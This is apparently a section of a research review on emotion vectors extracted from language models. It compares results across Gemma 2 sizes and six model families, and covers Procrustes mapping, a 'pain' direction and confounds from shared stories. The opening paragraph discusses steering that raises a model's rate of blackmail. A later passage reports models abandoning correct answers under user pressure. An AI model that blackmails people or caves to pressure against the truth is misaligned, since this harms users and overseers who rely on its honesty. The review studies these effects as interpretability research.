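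General valence can't explain the blackmail results, since "happy" and "sad" had similar effects, but a neighboring concept could. The "desperate" vector may raise the blackmail rate because it represents having few options left, as Peiris's objection would suggest, or because it overlaps with "trapped" and "panicked". Researchers could test the overlap by steering with those two vectors at the same strength, then with the part of "desperate" that is perpendicular to both. If only the shared part raised the blackmail rate, "desperate" would be too specific a name for what causes the behavior.

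## Repeating the extraction in models of other sizes and families

Researchers have repeated one extraction procedure in several models to test whether emotion vectors are specific to one model or similar across many, and whether larger models give clearer vectors. The evidence that different models give similar results is fairly strong. The evidence that larger models give clearer vectors is mixed, although one might expect them to because they generally understand text better.

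### One procedure on six Gemma models

In his study of the Gemma 2 family, Hollowell applied the 171-emotion procedure to models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google released each size in an untuned version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. Hollowell ran the same stories through all six models and again used the layer about two-thirds of the way through.

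He registered his predictions before extracting vectors from the five models he hadn't yet studied. For most measures, he also set the smallest change he would count as a finding, which was .15 for a correlation with human ratings and 1 percentage point for a component's share of the variance. These steps make it harder to run dozens of comparisons and report only the ones that look interesting, although he settled some details of the tests after the extraction.

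| Model | Variance along PC1 | Correlation of PC1 with valence | Correlation of PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, untuned | 31.6% | .711 | .499 |
| 2B, tuned | 31.9% | .764 | .363 |
| 9B, untuned | 29.8% | .715 | .577 |
| 9B, tuned | 29.2% | .777 | .554 |
| 27B, untuned | 26.7% | .720 | .668 |
| 27B, tuned | 27.3% | .772 | .578 |

PC1's share fell by almost 5 points in both versions as model size increased, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. The drop was far larger than the choice of stories could explain. The share also fell with the raw vectors, so the cleaning step isn't responsible.

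A smaller share doesn't mean that larger models represent pleasantness less clearly, because the correlation between PC1 and valence stayed about the same. It means that the emotions also differ in other ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions effectively share the variance:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one component. The ratio is 4 if four components each have 25% of the variance, but 1.9 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. In the untuned Gemma models, the ratio rose from 6.9 at 2 billion parameters to 8.4 at 27 billion.

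The extra directions did not make the emotions much easier to tell apart. Hollowell assigned held-out stories to whichever of the 171 emotions had the nearest average activation. From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points in the untuned versions and fell by 0.3 in the tuned ones. This test could miss an advantage of larger models, because Claude wrote all the stories and their vocabulary already reveals much about the emotion. But the result does not support the idea that a larger model gives clearly better vectors.

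Google used a different training method for the largest model, so size may not account for all of the decline in PC1's share. But the share also fell between the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which were trained with the same method. It fell by 1.8 points in the untuned models and 2.7 in the tuned ones, so the change in training method can't explain the whole decline.

In the four smaller models, the logit lens typically ranks an emotion's own word fairly high from the first layer on, but in both 27-billion-parameter models it does so only from layer 23 of 46. This difference could be due to size or the training method.

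### An arousal trend that depends on one layer

The table's last column suggests that larger models organize emotions more clearly by arousal. The correlation rose by .168 in the untuned models and .215 in the tuned ones. Both increases exceeded the floor, but neither passed the registered significance test.

That test was too strict because it treated the correlations as if they came from different sets of emotions, when both used the same 45. Hollowell therefore also resampled the 45 emotions, using the same sample for every model each time. By this test, both increases were significant (p < .0001).

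Even so, the increase depends heavily on which layer represents the smallest model. That model has 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. He had also registered layer 18 as a check:

| Layer used for the 2B model | Rise from 2B to 27B, untuned | Rise from 2B to 27B, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | .168 | .215 |
| 18 | .012 | .119 |

At layer 18, the untuned 2-billion-parameter model has an arousal correlation of .656, almost the same as the largest model's .668. A smaller increase remains in the tuned models. It is below the floor but still significant when the emotions are resampled. The increases are also smaller with the two larger sets of human ratings.

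A likely explanation is that arousal moves between the second and third components. The two together recover arousal about equally well in all six models. Hollowell recommends comparing models over a range of layers and measuring how much arousal information several components contain together.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning changed the arrangement of the emotions very little. Averaged over the three sizes, it raised the correlation with valence by .056 and lowered the correlation with arousal by .083. Both changes are well below the floor. Hollowell had predicted that both correlations would rise. The emotion vectors therefore don't seem to depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

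Tuning could still change how strongly a model activates these vectors. To test this, Hollowell used each tuned model's vectors to measure the activations of both versions of the model on his 500 neutral dialogues. The average readings for the 171 emotions correlated at more than .99 between versions, but most of this agreement came from the large component that all activations share. After he subtracted each model's average activation, the correlation was .83 at 2 billion parameters, −.12 at 9 billion and .95 at 27 billion. A few dimensions with unusually high variance caused the disagreement at 9 billion.

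In the largest model, tuning lowered the readings for guilt and nostalgia most and raised those for "resigned", "docile" and several kinds of anxiety. These changes correlated at only about .2 with the changes in the smaller models and were at most weakly related to those that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, so they are weak evidence of a more submissive character.

### Predicting one model's vectors from another's

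Vectors from two models can't be compared entry by entry. They have 2,304 entries in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 4,608 in the largest, and the same entry need not mean the same thing in both. The map mentioned earlier solves this by carrying vectors from one model's space to the other's:

ŷ(e) = s Q x(e)

Here x(e) is the vector for emotion e in the first model, and ŷ(e) is the map's prediction for the second. Q rotates the vectors into the second model's space, possibly also reflecting them, and s scales them all by the same factor. The fit, known as a Procrustes fit, chooses Q and s to bring the predictions as close as possible to the second model's actual vectors.

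Suppose one model has the vectors (1, 0) for "happy" and (0, 1) for "calm", and another has (0, 2) and (−2, 0) for the same emotions. A map that rotates vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise and doubles their length turns the first pair into the second. If "sad" is (−1, 0) in the first model, the map predicts (0, −2) in the second. The prediction succeeds if the second model's "sad" vector is the closest of its emotion vectors to this point.

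Hollowell divided the emotions into five groups, fitted the map on four and used it to predict the vectors in the fifth, repeating this until he had a prediction for every emotion. He did this in both directions for all fifteen pairs of models. Of the 5,130 predicted vectors, only two were closer to another emotion's real vector than to the right one. When he mapped from the smallest untuned model to the largest, a predicted vector typically had a cosine similarity of .972 with the real one.

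The map can't adjust the position of any single emotion, so the models must arrange the emotions in nearly the same way. The match extends beyond valence and arousal. When Hollowell removed the first two components from both models, the correct emotion still ranked first in 96.5% of cases. When he kept only the first ten components of the first model's vectors, the correct emotion ranked first in 74%, so the smaller components also contribute.

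### Twelve small models from six families

The Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other families. Jeong compared twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, an untuned and a tuned version from each of six model lines. Jeong ran the same short passages for 20 emotions and a neutral category through each model, subtracted the average over all 21, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair.

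Models from five of the six families ranked the pairs in a similar order. The rank correlation between their tuned versions averaged .83, ranging from .74 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B) to .92 (two Llama models of different sizes). The untuned and tuned versions of the same model had a rank correlation of .92 or higher, which supports Hollowell's conclusion about instruction tuning.

Emotion similarities also correlated at .81 between two models that behave differently. Under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned correct answers in 80% of test conversations and Llama 3.2 3B in 20%. Jeong concludes that the difference in behavior arises outside the emotion representation. This is plausible, but the evidence is only one pair of models, and there was no strong reason to expect that giving in to pressure would depend on how similar emotions such as "sad" and "gloomy" are to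 each other.

The number of passages is a bigger concern. Jeong mentions several passages per emotion in one place and 21 labeled passages in another, which would be one per category. With so few, the measured similarity between two emotions partly reflects the particular passages used. Every model processed the same passages, so these could also account for some of the agreement between models.

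The exception was Gemma-3 1B. The similarities in its untuned version correlated at only .17 to .25 with those in the other models, including its own tuned version. Its activations nearly all point the same way, with a cosine similarity of .997 between neutral sentences.

Subtracting the average doesn't necessarily solve this problem, as an example with four emotions shows:

| Emotion | Activation | After subtracting the average, (1000, 0) |
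|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (990, 2) | (−10, 2) |
| Scared | (1010, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Calm | (1010, −2) | (10, −2) |
| Serene | (990, −2) | (−10, −2) |

Only the second entry contains the emotion. The first is large in every activation and varies by 1% for reasons unrelated to emotion, such as punctuation. Before the subtraction, any two activations have a cosine above .9999. Afterwards, the cosine is −.92 between "afraid" and "scared" and +.92 between "scared" and "calm". The second entry still contains the emotion, but the cosines mostly reflect the variation in the first.

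Jeong first tried to correct for this by shifting and rescaling each model's table of similarities. This can't work, because a correlation doesn't change when we add a constant to all the values in one table or multiply them by a positive number. We have to remove the dominant direction from the vectors before computing the cosines. The neutral-text projection did this in Khan and colleagues' Qwen models and might work here too, but Jeong did not use it. Gemma-3 1B may therefore represent emotions much like the other models.

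Jeong instead calls the model's representation "immature" and suggests that instruction tuning organizes it, because the tuned version agreed better with the other families (.53 to .63). This is possible, but the evidence comes from one model, and its deeper layers also produced invalid numbers at the precision Jeong used.

Jeong also found that activations for neutral sentences became less alike as model size increased (rank correlation −.82). This is weak evidence about size, because most families contributed only one size, and untuned and tuned versions of the same model are not independent. The finding also doesn't show that emotions become easier to separate. Jeong treats a wider spread of similarities between emotions as better separation, but the spread was smaller in larger models and largest in Gemma-3 1B. In the example above, the unrelated variation produces a wide spread.

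### A study that favors larger models

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found clearer separation in larger models. They collected about 400,000 short texts, including Reddit comments, rewritten comments and newly generated ones. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labeled each text with one of six emotions or as neutral. They trained a small two-layer neural network to predict the label from a model's final-layer activation at the last token. The table gives the accuracy for the tuned models, where chance is 14%.

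| Family | Smallest | | | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 71.7% | 1.7B: 75.1% | 4B: 78.7% | 8B: 80.6% |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 74.0% | – | 3B: 76.7% | 8B: 77.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from the smallest models, which are smaller than any in the Gemma 2 study. Llama improved by only half a point from 3 to 8 billion parameters. If size helps most below a few billion parameters, the results may conflict less than they seem to.

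The choice of layer also matters. Zhang and Zhong got 77.6% accuracy from the middle layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly higher than from the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter one. The final layer prepares the next token, so comparing models there partly measures how much information about emotion remains in that layer.

A trained network can also use nonlinear patterns that a difference of means misses. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give the network more inputs. Because a Qwen model provided the labels, some of the larger Qwen models' gain could come from closer agreement with its judgments. Hollowell used longer stories, 171 categories and a simpler classifier, so his result neither confirms nor contradicts theirs. Testing both classifiers on the same texts, at several layers of each model, would show which difference matters.

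### One pain direction in 25 models

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied the widest range of models. In *The Pain Axis*, they extracted a pain direction from 25 models in five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless sensations and neutral facts. Each sentence ended with "I feel:". They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then projected out the main directions of variation among the controls.

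The direction ranked a held-out pain sentence above a control sentence with a probability of .91 to 1.00, depending on the model. Small models separated the sentences about as well as large ones, and untuned models about as well as tuned ones. Because the scores were so close to the maximum, the test could hardly reveal an advantage of larger models.

The separation doesn't require a language model either. *World Properties without World Models* repeated the procedure with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context and word order, and got scores of .85 to .88. In the language models, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only .12 with the fear direction, but this rose to .58 when the researchers built both directions by subtracting neutral text, so the low figure mostly reflects the subtraction of control sentences about fear. The word vectors reproduced this effect of the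 baseline.

A test on conversations is more informative. In all 25 models, Tagliabue and colleagues found higher pain readings when a user mistreated the model than when a user described their own suffering. The average gap was 1.03 standard deviations, compared with −0.44 to +0.30 when measured with four sets of fixed word vectors. Changing insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" lowered the readings in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. The words are nearly the same, so the models must be using information about who the insult is aimed at.

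This doesn't establish that the direction represents the model's own pain. The readings come from the point where the model is about to reply, so they could reflect pain attributed to whoever speaks next. In three of the models, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* built one direction from first-person pain sentences and another from third-person ones. The cosine similarities between the two were .73, .67 and .63, which means that much of the direction represents pain regardless of who feels it.

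Steering also had similar effects across models. As the researchers added more of the pain direction, the models continued neutral sentences with vague discomfort, then with statements about being worthless or a failure, and finally with repetition or nonsense. The strength needed for each stage varied by model. The researchers tested harmful choices only in three Qwen 2.5 models, so those results are less general.

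Comparing the strength of a reading between models is harder than comparing what the vectors respond to. *Emotion Probes*, a set of notes on Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the use of emotion probes in that assessment. According to the notes, the model's responses to 450 questions showed that it represented its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. Such comparisons depend on how the readings are scaled, because each model has its own vectors and its own typical readings on ordinary text.

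### What agreement proves when the stories are the same

Suppose Claude's "scared" stories happen to contain more dogs than its "afraid" stories. Any model that processes them will represent the dogs, so the difference between its "scared" and "afraid" vectors will partly represent dogs. A map between two models can then distinguish the emotions using the dogs, so the similarity between the models will partly reflect an accident of the stories.

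Hollowell ran several versions of his map test that show how much the results depend on the stories. In some versions, the vectors on each side of the map came from different stories, either random halves of the full set or stories on separate topics.

| Vectors compared | Correct emotion ranked first |
|---|---|
| Two models, same stories | 99.4–100% |
| One model, separate random halves | 94.7–97.1% |
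| Two models, separate random halves | 92.4–96.5% |
| One model, separate topics | 87.7–92.4% |
| Two models, separate topics | 87.1–91.8% |

Vectors from two models given the same stories match better than vectors from one model given different stories. Part of this gap arises because the different-story comparison uses half as many stories for each set of vectors. But once the topics differ, using a second model as well makes almost no difference. These results are good evidence that the vectors don't depend on one particular Gemma 2 model, and they show that the near-perfect scores come partly from the shared text.

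Agreement between models makes it less likely that the results come from a software error or a quirk of one model. They could still come from a confound in the stories, which every model would pick up. The earlier comparison with word counts also limits what the agreement can show about a shared understanding of emotion.

It also leaves open why the models agree. Jeong suggests three possible reasons: learning to predict text may lead to this arrangement, the models may have learned it from overlapping training data, or it may reflect how English describes emotion. Comparing models trained on different languages, or on text that doesn't overlap, could help distinguish these explanations.

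A stronger test of the vectors would change both the model and the writer. One model would read Claude's stories, a model from another family would read a different writer's stories on other topics, and the map between the two would have to predict held-out emotions. Hollowell proposes a similar study in which some models also read a second writer's stories, so that researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the model or the text. Xing and colleagues' results suggest that the text will matter more, since the arrangement of their six emotions changed much more with the source than with the model.
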